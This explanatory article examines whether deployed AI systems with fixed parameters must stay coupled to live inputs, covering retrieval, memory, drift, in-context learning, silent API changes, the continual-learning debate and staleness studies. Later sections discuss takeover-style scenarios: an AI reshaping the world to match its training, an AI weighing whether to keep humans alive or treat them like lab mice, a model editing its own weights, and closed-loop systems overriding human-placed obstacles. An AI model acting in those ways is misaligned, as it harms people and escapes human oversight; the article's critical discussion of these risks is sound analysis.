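# Frozen and Online-Updating AI Systems: Must a Deployed System Stay Coupled to Live Inputs?

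## What stays fixed and what changes in a deployed AI system

A frozen AI system is one whose learned parameters do not change while people use it. An online-updating system changes its parameters during use, in response to the data it receives. Most large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are frozen. Their developers train them on data up to some date, then fix the parameters and deploy the model while the world keeps changing. Some people argue that such a system must stay connected to current inputs or lose its relevance, and some go further and argue that it is bound to become unstable. Both claims depend on whether "connected" means observing the present, looking up current information, or changing what the system has learned. A frozen system can do the first two but not the third.

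### Parameters, training and use

A parameter is a number inside a program that a training procedure sets from data. Suppose a simple mail filter holds one number for every word, such as +2 for "prize", +1 for "invoice" and −3 for "agenda". The filter adds up the numbers for the words in a message and sends the message to the junk folder if the total is above zero. Training means running the filter on thousands of messages that people have already sorted and shifting the numbers a little after each mistake. In use, the filter applies the numbers to new messages.

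Neural networks work the same way on a far larger scale. They consist of layers of connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the model makes mistakes. Engineers call these strengths "weights", which in most discussions means the same as "parameters". A mid-sized language model has about 27 billion of them.

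Developers build such a model in stages. They collect and clean the data, then run "pre-training", which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. "Post-training" refines the result with smaller datasets and feedback on the model's answers. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. Finally, developers put the model into a larger system, which can change while the model inside it stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, because ChatGPT adds a chat interface, content processing and web access.

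The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Later the developers gather feedback, train a new version, test it and replace the old one. Freezing gives testers a fixed object to examine. It also saves money. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on memory for language models, says most such systems run on fixed parameters because repeated updates are costly and complex.

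### Four routes by which the present reaches a system

A system computes its output as y = f(x; θ), where θ stands for the parameters and x for everything in the input. In a frozen system θ is constant, so the system can adapt only through changes in x. Observation, retrieval and stored memory all change x, while retraining and online updating change θ.

An observation is anything the system receives directly, such as a room temperature, a camera image, or a message that a user has just typed. It changes x for that one run. The effect on the output can be large. For example, a weather model with fixed weights can turn this morning's measurements into a forecast that nobody could have written when its training ended, though its rule for turning measurements into forecasts stays the same.

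In retrieval, software fetches documents or records at the time of a request and adds them to the model's input for that request only. A model with a January training cutoff can then answer a question about a law passed in June, if the search finds the right page and the model uses it correctly.

Stored memory does last, because the system writes notes on past episodes to a store outside the model and puts the relevant ones back into the input when a similar case comes up. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan and Taylor, 2026) tests such a store for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The method turns each episode, with its outcome or a later correction, into short rules in ordinary language. In tests with Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, success rates with memory started level with those of the same models without it, then rose as the store filled. The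 rates without memory stayed flat. Each model also beat its own baseline without memory when it used the store the other had built, which is good evidence that the useful material was outside the weights. Tablan and Taylor both work for The Memory Company, so an independent replication would be useful.

Changing the parameters alters f itself, so it can change the response to every input, including inputs unrelated to the new data. A developer can do this by periodic retraining, training a new version at intervals, testing it and replacing the old one. An online-updating system changes its parameters as new data arrives. Either way, a fact in the weights behaves differently from a record in a file. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers wrote twenty facts into Qwen3 models one after another, without resetting the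 weights in between. Varied training examples helped the models use a new fact on unseen questions more than strict repetition did, whereas a database needs only one correct entry.

Changes to a model's weights are also harder to undo than changes to the documents it retrieves. If retrieval brings up a harmful document, someone can delete it, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody yet has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Many developers release their models in compressed form, with each weight rounded to one of a few stored values. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a partial solution that writes new knowledge only into the gaps this rounding leaves. The update is a separate file, and subtracting it restores the released model, but this removes all the facts in the file, both wanted and unwanted.

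The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, calls a fixed algorithm "locked" and notes that a continuously learning one may give a different output from the one originally cleared for the same inputs. Repeating an input can therefore test whether a system is frozen. If the complete input is the same, including any retrieved documents and stored notes, a frozen system will give the same output, or the same spread of likely outputs if it is a language model that picks its words partly at random. The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of system. Its definition, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), describes a system that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) explains that adaptiveness means self-learning that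 changes behaviour during use, and that a system without it can still count as AI.

### Live input and changing parameters

Live input is information about the present that reaches a system in use. A system is coupled if its outputs depend on live input. Both coupled and uncoupled systems may be frozen or updating, which gives four combinations.

| | Parameters stay fixed in use | Parameters change in use |
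|---|---|---|
| **No live input** | A printed almanac | A system that trains only on its own output |
| **Live input** | A thermostat; a language model with search; a language model without search, through the user's message alone | A mail filter that learns from each message |

An almanac receives no new information after it is printed, and the reader supplies the date by turning to the right page. It can still give the right time of high tide for every day of the year because people can calculate the tides in advance. The publisher prints a new edition for the following year.

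A thermostat has a setting and a switching rule but no learned parameters, so it is trivially frozen, yet it needs live input to do anything useful. A language model without search is a less obvious example of a coupled system, but it qualifies because a user's message can contain news. If a user writes that a minister resigned this morning, the model's answer can take that into account. Anything the user leaves out has to come from the training data. Adding search puts more current information into the input without changing any weights.

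The mail filter described earlier is frozen if the numbers it assigns to words stay the same, and updating if it changes them each time somebody marks a message as junk. Large language models that update this way are hard to find outside research. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, an undated blog post, says that no one yet ships true online weight updates from user data at scale, and that companies deploy a mix of frequent post-training, retrieval and memory. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative took the same view of the most advanced models.

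Some research comes close to changing a model's parameters without live input. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was given its own weights, a set of graded answers to practice maths problems, and a programming workspace. It had no internet access and the training tools were switched off, but it could edit the weights directly. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, while five of the eight sessions in that series ended with the edit withdrawn. The work has had no peer review or known replication. People supplied the graded problems, so the model did not rely only on its own output, but its weights changed in a session that contained no information about the present day.

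In a design from Google Research, the model updates its weights during a scheduled offline phase in which it takes no input, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. It first moves what it picked up during use into its long-term weights. Then it generates its own samples, filters them and trains on those that remain. The design as a whole is still coupled to live inputs, because the material for the offline phase includes earlier live input. The article describes the design as not yet shipped.

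### Kinds of drift

Drift is change over time in the inputs a system meets, or in the relation between those inputs and the right outputs. Statisticians express this with probabilities. Let X be an input and y the right output for it. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) splits the joint probability at time t into two factors:

P_t(X, y) = P_t(X) × P_t(y | X)

P_t(X) is how common each input is, and P_t(y | X) is the probability that y is the right answer for that input. Either factor can change, or both at once.

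Suppose the office with the mail filter opens a branch in Lisbon and starts receiving messages in Portuguese. The mix of inputs has changed, but advertisements should still be classified as advertisements. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls this "virtual drift" or "data drift". Now suppose that messages headed "invoice attached" came from genuine suppliers for years, until fraudsters started using the same wording. The input is the same as before, but its correct classification has changed, which is "real drift" or "concept drift".

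What people want from the system can change as well. Staff who used to throw away newsletters about trade fairs may start to want them, although nothing about the newsletters or their senders is different. If y stands for "what the staff would do with this message", this too is a change in P_t(y | X), and the formula alone cannot separate it from the fraud case. The evidence for it lies somewhere else, though. Facts about senders will expose a fraud, whereas only the staff's own choices reveal a new preference. (The "criterion drift" of *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) is a different matter: it affects learning in the way that real drift does, but its cause is the learning algorithm's own choices.)

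Drift may be abrupt, or it may be gradual, with old and new kinds of data mixed together for a while. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the word for changes that one cannot foresee, so it treats seasonal temperature changes as part of what a model should learn in the first place. The tides in the almanac would not count as drift under this definition either, because they are predictable.

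Staleness is the loss in performance that drift has caused since the system's last training, but drift is a poor guide to staleness. According to the 2023 survey, the connection between real drift and a model's losses is rather vague and depends heavily on the model and the set-up. For example, the mail filter may do badly on the Lisbon messages because it has no numbers for Portuguese words, even though no right answer has changed. And if the right answer changes for a type of message that never arrives, the filter's performance doesn't suffer.

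### In-context learning

A language model given the lines "blue: 4", "green: 5" and "yellow: 6", followed by "red:", will probably continue with 3, the number of letters, even though nobody trained it on this exercise. This is called in-context learning, a change in behaviour caused by the current input while the parameters stay the same. Researchers first noted it in GPT-3, according to *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025). In-context learning makes the word "frozen" look doubtful, since the model appears to have learned something while in use.

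A mathematical result seems at first to deepen the doubt. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, an attention layer blends information from the surrounding text into the piece of text at hand, and the next layer multiplies the result by a weight matrix W. Let a be what the attention layer passes on when the examples are absent, and a′ what it passes on when they are present. With the examples in place, the multiplication gives Wa′. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that one would get exactly the same result by removing the examples and using W + ΔW in place of W, where

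ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

For example, with the single numbers W = 2, a = 3 and a′ = 4, the layer computes 2 × 4 = 8 when the examples are present. Without them, adding ΔW = 2 × 1 × 3 / 9 = 2/3 to W gives (2 + 2/3) × 3, which is again 8. So the examples have the same effect as a small edit to the weights.

But no edit takes place. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the hardware never computes it; in the example, W stays at 2 throughout. The formula also contains a, which depends on the piece of text the model is processing, so ΔW differs from one piece to the next and there is no single edited model to save. They add that the update resembles gradient descent, the standard training procedure, partly because any series of additive changes can be written in that form. Their experiments used transformers trained on linear functions, and the later generalisation leaves models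 trained on language to future work.

A system that uses in-context learning is therefore still frozen. The learned behaviour lasts only as long as the examples stay in the input. Stored memory can supply them again each time, so a model with fixed weights can come to act, over months, much like one whose weights are updated. Test-time training counts as online updating because it changes a small set of parameters with each input. If the system discarded those changes after every request, test-time training would differ little in practice from in-context learning.

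### Services whose model changes without notice

Most people use a language model through a service, and the product name can stay the same while the system behind it changes. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether a number is prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The two versions were openly distinct, so the result shows how much behaviour can change between releases but is not evidence of hidden changes.

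*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested GPT-5 in October through its API, which lets other software use the model directly, and compared the results with another benchmark's results from August. Negative behaviours outnumbered positive ones by about ten to one in August, but that ratio had roughly reversed by October. Different teams ran the two tests, which might explain some of the gap, but an older model, GPT-4o, scored roughly the same both times.

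The most systematic evidence comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 access points run by ten providers and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible next words. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged only shifts far outside an access point's normal variation. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers and none at OpenAI. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers said they could not share details, and two others did not reply.

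The method cannot distinguish a new model from an old one running with new hardware or software, and some known incidents did not involve changes to the weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's message. It also mentions infrastructure faults at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model.

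When a provider swaps one fixed model for another, the service is frozen between releases and changes with each one. This counts as periodic retraining if the provider trains each new version offline, however often the swap happens and whether or not anyone announces it. A user who sees different behaviour in October than in August can't be sure whether the provider replaced the model, updated it online or rewrote its prompt. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' files, so a person who needs the weights to stay fixed can keep a copy and run it on their own machine.

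## The argument that a system must stay coupled to the present

The argument for keeping a deployed system connected to current inputs has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The environment in which people use the system changes.
2. A trained system encodes its environment as it was when developers collected the training data.
3. The system's usefulness depends on how well what it encodes matches the environment as it is now.
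4. Without new input, the match gets worse.
5. So the system must keep receiving live input to remain useful.

This argument works well for a language model that answers questions about current politics. It does not work for every AI system, because each premise has exceptions and people mean different things by "coupled" and "relevant".

### Exceptions to the premises

Some environments don't change. Seven times eight is always 56, and a chess program from ten years ago plays as well as it did then, although its ranking may fall as programmers release stronger rivals.

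Closely controlled environments can also change. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examines five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. The prediction models had to learn from each new configuration without getting worse on the older ones, which stayed in production. Continual learning methods, which aim to do both, cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to baselines that included online learning and ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new data), so updating alone did not account for the gain. The change was also milder than the argument assumes, because what the models had learned about the old configurations stayed accurate as new ones were added.

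Training data always come from the past, but a general rule can stay true after the facts it was learned from have changed. A model trained on newspapers from the 1990s learns the names of ministers and the grammar of English. Most of the names are out of date within a few years, while the grammar stays correct for decades.

A system can also be useful without matching the present. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested measuring AI progress by how fast a system trained only on data up to 1700 could work out general relativity (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). The cutoff makes the system useful for this test, because more recent text would reveal the answer.

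Finally, the match need not get worse if somebody keeps the environment from changing. Warehouse operators do this when they fix the shelves in place and mark the floor so that robots meet the same layout every day. A sufficiently powerful AI system could in principle do the same by preventing or reversing any change that its training had not covered, though few people would want to live in a world kept that way. Its parameters could then stay fixed for good, but it would still need live input to detect changes before reversing them.

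### What "coupled" and "relevant" can mean

Out-of-date parameters do no harm if the input supplies what is missing, so the argument supports different conclusions depending on what "coupled" means.

If staying coupled to the present means observing it, a system must do so wherever the right output depends on present conditions. An autopilot, for example, needs to know the aircraft's current height, which training cannot supply. A completely frozen system can meet this requirement by taking the height as an input.

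If staying coupled to the present means looking things up, a system must do so for tasks that depend on facts that have changed since its training cutoff and that the user has not provided. For example, an assistant that answers questions about train times needs this week's timetable, but it can read it the same way it read earlier ones.

To conclude that a system must keep learning, in the sense of changing its parameters, one must also assume that no input would let its existing parameters do the job. This is true of the mail filter, which cannot use a written warning about fraudulent invoices, so somebody has to change its parameters. A language model, however, might handle the same fraud after reading one sentence about it. Whether a system must keep learning therefore depends on what it can do with its input, not only on whether the world changes.

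"Relevant" is equally ambiguous, since it may mean accurate, useful or able to survive. The premises about matching mostly concern accuracy, which does not always determine usefulness or survival. A ten-year-old dictionary lacks some new words but is still useful to most readers. The old chess program is as accurate as ever, but its users may leave for a stronger one. Whether a system keeps its users depends on rivals, prices and habit, and some inaccurate software survives for years because replacing it would cost too much. The claim that a system cut off from the present is bound to become unstable is stronger still, and needs premises about how the system's errors grow.

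### Arguments that systems must keep learning

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and his former student Khurram Javed argue that a system must keep learning. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, they presented their "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore only approximate the world and must keep updating its approximation. This could apply even in a world that never changed, just as a walker who can carry only one sheet of a map has to swap sheets as she goes.

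But swapping map sheets is closer to retrieval than to learning. The hypothesis supports continuously updating the parameters only if some of what the agent needs can't be stored elsewhere and fetched. Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in the answer, because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously.

Patel (2025) made the best-known argument for the learning version in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, where he called the lack of continual learning in language models a "huge huge problem". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do most of what people can do.) He mainly complained that the models do not improve at a job, rather than that their facts go out of date. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy up transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast, and rated the models five out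 of ten at such tasks. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs, its later suggestions improved, but only until the session ended, whereas his human editors kept getting better.

Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then sending her away and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would play well on the first try, however good the notes became. The comparison adds a premise the general argument lacks, that some skills can't be passed on as text. He estimated that if AI progress stopped at its mid-2025 level, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

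### Is continual learning necessary, and is it hard?

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised Patel's position as being that continual learning is both necessary and unsolved. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has disputed that it is necessary and expects it to be solved soon.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that in August 2025 Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sided with Patel. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought the question was a distraction, because scaling existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

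In an interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei explained why he doubted that models need to learn on the job. Training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and in-context learning partly substitutes for learning on the job. A person would need days or weeks to read the million words that a model can take in at once. He thought broad knowledge and in-context learning might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He also saw a good chance that Anthropic would solve learning on the job within a year or two.

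Amodei's main example was programming. A new engineer may take six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read it as part of its input. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his own view, since it means that the input is enough whenever it contains the necessary knowledge. They disagree about how much of an experienced worker's knowledge can be put into a form that a model can read.

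Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, took a position between the two in a reply that appears with a copy of Patel's essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same for a model. Current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt regarded both as differences of degree and noted that both were improving. He also guessed that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had yet made this easy to use. If so, the saxophone comparison understates what existing methods can do, because they already let a model practise, although developers do this before release.

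In another reply, a writer of the scenario *AI 2027* gave even odds of human-like online learning by the end of 2028. In this forecast, AI systems would first become superhuman programmers and then speed up research on online learning. The writer imagined developers achieving it by fine-tuning their models every week and later every day, a form of periodic retraining.

Patel was not persuaded at the time. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* pointed out that AI companies were paying for elaborate environments where models could practice using web browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that this effort would be pointless if a system that learned like a person were close. He also predicted in his newsletter, the Dwarkesh Podcast, that companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, but that matching human learning might take another five to ten years.

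By late 2026 Patel had changed his mind about the timing, though not about the need. In August, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he still held that AIs could not do whole jobs as well as people by writing notes to themselves from session to session. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027, because AI systems would automate AI research. He had heard similar reasoning from the *AI 2027* writer. Later that month he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics, but still couldn't be his video editor.

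Douglas's prediction for 2026 therefore looks unlikely to come true, while Amodei's one to two years have not run out. As for whether human-like learning on the job is necessary, Patel's own description of GPT-6 shows how far a system can get without it. The evidence about everyday work is weaker. Much of Patel's comes from his own podcast, and Amodei's comes from programming at a company that sells programming tools. Tablan and Taylor's agents succeeded more often as they stored written rules, which shows that notes can carry some experience forward, but their tasks were done with software, where text works best. A fairer test would be to give one copy of a model six months of notes on a job, train another copy on the same six months of experience, and compare their work.

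### Would an advanced AI need living people?

Some people apply the coupling argument to the survival of humanity. If an advanced AI needs fresh information, and people are an irreplaceable source of it, then the AI has a reason to keep people alive. The essay *AI Needs Us?* makes this argument about a superintelligent AI whose goal is to know as much as possible. A model of humanity is always a simplification, and the essay proposes that no accurate shortcut exists. It cites Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million zeros have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them, whereas a human life may have no description much shorter than itself.

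The essay also appeals to chaos, in which tiny differences grow quickly. Predicting even the ninth collision on a billiard table requires accounting for the gravity of a person standing beside it. On this argument, the only way to find out what people will do is to let them do it, and an AI that destroyed humanity would lose this information for good.

But high complexity doesn't make data worth having. The record of a million coin tosses has almost the greatest complexity possible for its length, and nobody learns anything from it. One reader of the essay similarly argued that an AI that wanted as much knowledge as possible could compute the digits of pi forever, and might prefer to use the atoms in human bodies to build more computers. The essay's author replied that a superintelligent AI would value more complex subjects, such as humanity, over simpler ones. But the conclusion then depends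 on an added assumption about what the AI wants. Another commenter argued that an AI looking for interesting things could create better ones than those that already exist.

A further difficulty is that an AI might need some real people to check its simulations against, but have no use for them once the simulations were good enough. The essay argues that rare events and small cultural shifts would make any approximate simulation unreliable, and that an exact one might contain conscious beings, whom it would be wrong to switch off. The second point only helps if the AI already cares about not killing, and that concern would protect people better than their value as data.

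The AI would have other sources of information. Telescopes and laboratory experiments provide data about much more than people. Game-playing programs have reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves, though how far a language model can learn from its own output is a separate question. Current training methods depend heavily on human writing and feedback, but later ones may not.

Even if an AI did need people, it might not treat them well. Laboratories need mice, so they breed them, keep them in cages and kill them when the experiment is over. One commenter on the essay imagined thousands of planets where real people live under an artificial sky as part of a study. They would supply data but have no control over their future. The AI might also need only a small sample of people.

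### Open and closed loops

Another line of thought is that connection is a source of danger. It uses a distinction from control theory, the branch of engineering for regulating machines. In a closed-loop system, the results of the system's actions return as input and so affect what it does next, which doesn't happen in an open-loop system.

Suppose a room loses 0.1 kilowatts of heat for every degree Celsius it is warmer than the outside air. When it is 5 °C outside, a heater with a constant output of 1.5 kilowatts holds the room at 20 °C. If the outside air cools to 0 °C, the room drops to 15 °C and stays there, because the heater is open-loop and does not respond to the room's temperature. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the room's temperature and running the heater at an average of 2 kilowatts, which brings the room back to 20 °C.

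A system can be coupled to live input without being closed-loop, and it can be closed-loop without learning. A heater controlled by an outdoor thermometer has live input but is open-loop, because warming the room doesn't change the reading outside. A room thermostat is closed-loop, because the heat it turns on changes the temperature it measures, but it doesn't learn.

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* argues that closing the loop is what gives a system the potential to optimise. An open-loop paperclip machine can be very good at making paperclips, but it cannot detect that it is making too few and improve. A person has to improve it, and so has a chance to ask whether the change is a good idea. The essay therefore proposes restricting AI that can modify its behaviour without a training process that involves people, especially AI that improves itself or trains other AI. Its guess is that a moratorium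 might make us 20% safer.

The claim about optimisation is too strong. A route planner with a stored map can compare thousands of routes and choose the shortest without any feedback. Feedback lets a system recover when the map is wrong. If a road is closed, the planner's route is useless, whereas a system that sees the results of its actions can try another way. The danger comes from the same ability, because people might have put the obstacle there on purpose. For example, if someone opens a window to cool the room, the thermostat runs the heater harder and cancels much of the effect.

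The essay concedes that the line between open-loop and closed-loop systems is hard to draw. No physical system is perfectly open-loop, and joining two open-loop systems can create a closed loop. Freezing a language model is not enough to keep it open-loop, because it can still close the loop through its memory and context. For example, an agent that writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again works in a closed loop, even though its parameters never change.

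One comment on the essay proposed a narrower definition, under which a loop is closed only if the system receives an evaluation of its results against some objective. The programming agent would qualify because an error message is such an evaluation, but a chatbot that only rereads its own earlier words would not. Another comment noted that factories have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and that self-driving cars and even some ovens work similarly. A general ban would cover all of these. Control engineers already limit how fast, how far and in which direction such a system may adjust its settings, and the comment recommended starting from those limits when deciding where a person must be involved.

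## How much accuracy fixed models lose over time

Researchers measure staleness by training a model on data up to one date and testing it on later periods. Some models hold their accuracy for years, while others lose almost all of it on questions about events just after the training cutoff. The loss depends largely on whether the task requires recent facts that the input does not contain.

### How to measure staleness

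A model may score lower on newer questions because its training data is out of date or for another reason, such as the questions being harder. Suppose a model with training data up to the end of 2023 answers 80% of questions about 2023 correctly, but only 70% of questions about 2025. To measure how much of the drop comes from outdated training data, a researcher can give the 2025 questions to a second model that differs only in having more recent training data. If that model scores 74%, outdated training data accounts for four of the ten lost points, and the other six have some other cause.

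Leaked information can distort this comparison between older and newer models. If the newer model saw the test answers in its training data, its score overstates the benefit of fresh data. If the older model's training data run past its stated cutoff, its score understates how much accuracy a model frozen at that cutoff would lose. Test questions can also leak later information. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) warns that such information can get past a search engine's date filter, because publishers update old articles and later events affect how results are ranked. Its own questions come from fixed monthly snapshots of the news.

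Telling a model to ignore what it knows only partly removes the advantage that knowledge gives it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage on questions whose answers had come out before the models' training cutoffs. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not eliminate the advantage, even when the written reasoning mentioned nothing from 2023 or later.

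### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. From 50 million candidates, its engineers picked the search terms that best fit 1,152 past data points from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They updated the model in 2009 and then left it largely unchanged until October 2013.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that by February 2013 Google Flu Trends was predicting more than double the CDC's figure for doctor visits for flu-like illness. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. A simple projection from the CDC's older figures had an average error about a third lower than Google's, and combining the two sources cut Google's error by more than half.

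Google Flu Trends was partly flawed from the start. Its terms were chosen from a very large pool using few data points, so some matched the flu only because both peak in winter, and the first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came out of season. Google also changed its search engine. It reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Lazer and his co-authors thought these changes were the more likely cause of the later errors, because they altered how often people searched for flu-related terms whether or not more people were ill.

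Google Flu Trends constantly received new searches, so it was always a coupled system. But its parameters held an outdated relation between searches and illness, the "real drift" described earlier, and more searches could not correct that. The correction required the CDC's figures on how many people had gone to the doctor.

### Language models tested on later text

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues ran an early controlled test on language models in *Mind the Gap* (2021). They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and a control model on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019, then tested both on the same articles from those two years. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

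| Test material | Control model | Older model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (public collection) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| News (larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |

The gap between the fixed model and the control widened month by month. Its size also depended on how much of the control's training data came from the test period, since a larger share makes the fixed model look worse by comparison. That share was 35% for the larger news collection and 6% for the public one.

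Performance fell fastest on names and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. Words that were new or had suddenly become common, such as "Novichok", had a perplexity of about 110, five times the average. Perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article, but 76 the second time if the first appearance was still in the model's input. The model could then copy the word without having learned it in training.

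A model 60% larger made better predictions, but they worsened at the same rate over time. By late 2019, the smaller control model, trained on more recent data, was outperforming it. These models had fewer than half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Today's models may well handle unfamiliar words better, but increasing a model's size can't supply facts from after its training ended, such as who won a later election.

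### Gradual, sudden and erratic decay

The best-known figure on staleness comes from much simpler models. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets about weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. For each of the 128 pairs they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation trained a model on one year of data up to a random date, then tested it on data from a later one. They divided the later error by the error at training time:

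E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

MSE is the mean squared error, t₀ is the training date, and dT is the model's age in days. A ratio of 2 means the error has doubled. Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of the pairs, even though they had chosen datasets without abrupt changes. The training dates were random, so a single unusual year is unlikely to have produced this pattern.

The decay took several forms:

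- **Gradual:** the error rose slowly, at most in a straight line, and sometimes fell again for a while.
- **Sudden:** the model worked well for a long time, then its error shot up. One neural network predicted the weather in Basel accurately for about a year before this happened.
- **Rising variance:** the typical error stayed low, but the gap between good and bad cases widened. An operator who watched only the average would have missed it.

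Some errors also rose and fell with the seasons. When Vela and colleagues trained a network on three months of weather instead of a full year, the seasonal swings in error grew larger and the peaks higher. A network trained without winter data does badly in January however recent its data are, so some apparent ageing is caused by gaps in the training data.

The choice of model mattered as much as the data. A simple linear model stayed accurate for years on the Basel weather data, where the neural network had failed. A model of patient traffic at a hospital also kept its accuracy, although the data drifted downwards and contained serious outliers. The 91% figure does not measure how severe the degradation was. The models initially explained 70% to 90% of the variation in the data. If the error of a model that explains 90% doubles and the variation stays the same, the model still explains about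 80%, which may be good enough for many uses.

### Missing facts and worse reasoning

Tests on news questions show large accuracy losses in newer language models, but these tests combine several effects. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, used language models to turn daily news into 31,510 questions covering 2020 to 2024. Average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.7% to 50.7% over that period, ending about the same as guessing. On four-option questions, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%.

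Staleness does not explain all of the lost accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has an April 2024 cutoff, scored 81% on true-or-false questions about 2020 and 74% on those about 2023, though both years came before its cutoff. Its score then dropped to 64% for 2024. Mixtral-8x7B fell to 36%, well below chance, because it increasingly declined to answer and the researchers counted refusals as errors.

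Li and colleagues provide better evidence that the training cutoff matters. They scored forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% scores 0.25 and perfect foresight scores 0. On questions about the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. DeepSeek's training data covered most or all of those months, while GPT-5.1's ended in September. On questions about events after both cutoffs, the two models scored about the same. Each model's error also jumped at its own cutoff rather than at a shared date.

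But this jump came more from losing hindsight than from losing skill. On questions from before every model's cutoff, the nine models averaged 0.11, while human forecasters had scored 0.232 when the questions were new. On later questions, whose answers the models could not have known, they predicted about as well as people did, averaging 0.24 to the human 0.243.

*FOReCAst* (2025) found that models had no clear advantage on questions about events close to their training cutoff. One would expect such an advantage if old models also reasoned worse about recent events. The paper's explanation is that forecasting means reasoning about things that had not happened when training ended, whether they come one month or two years later.

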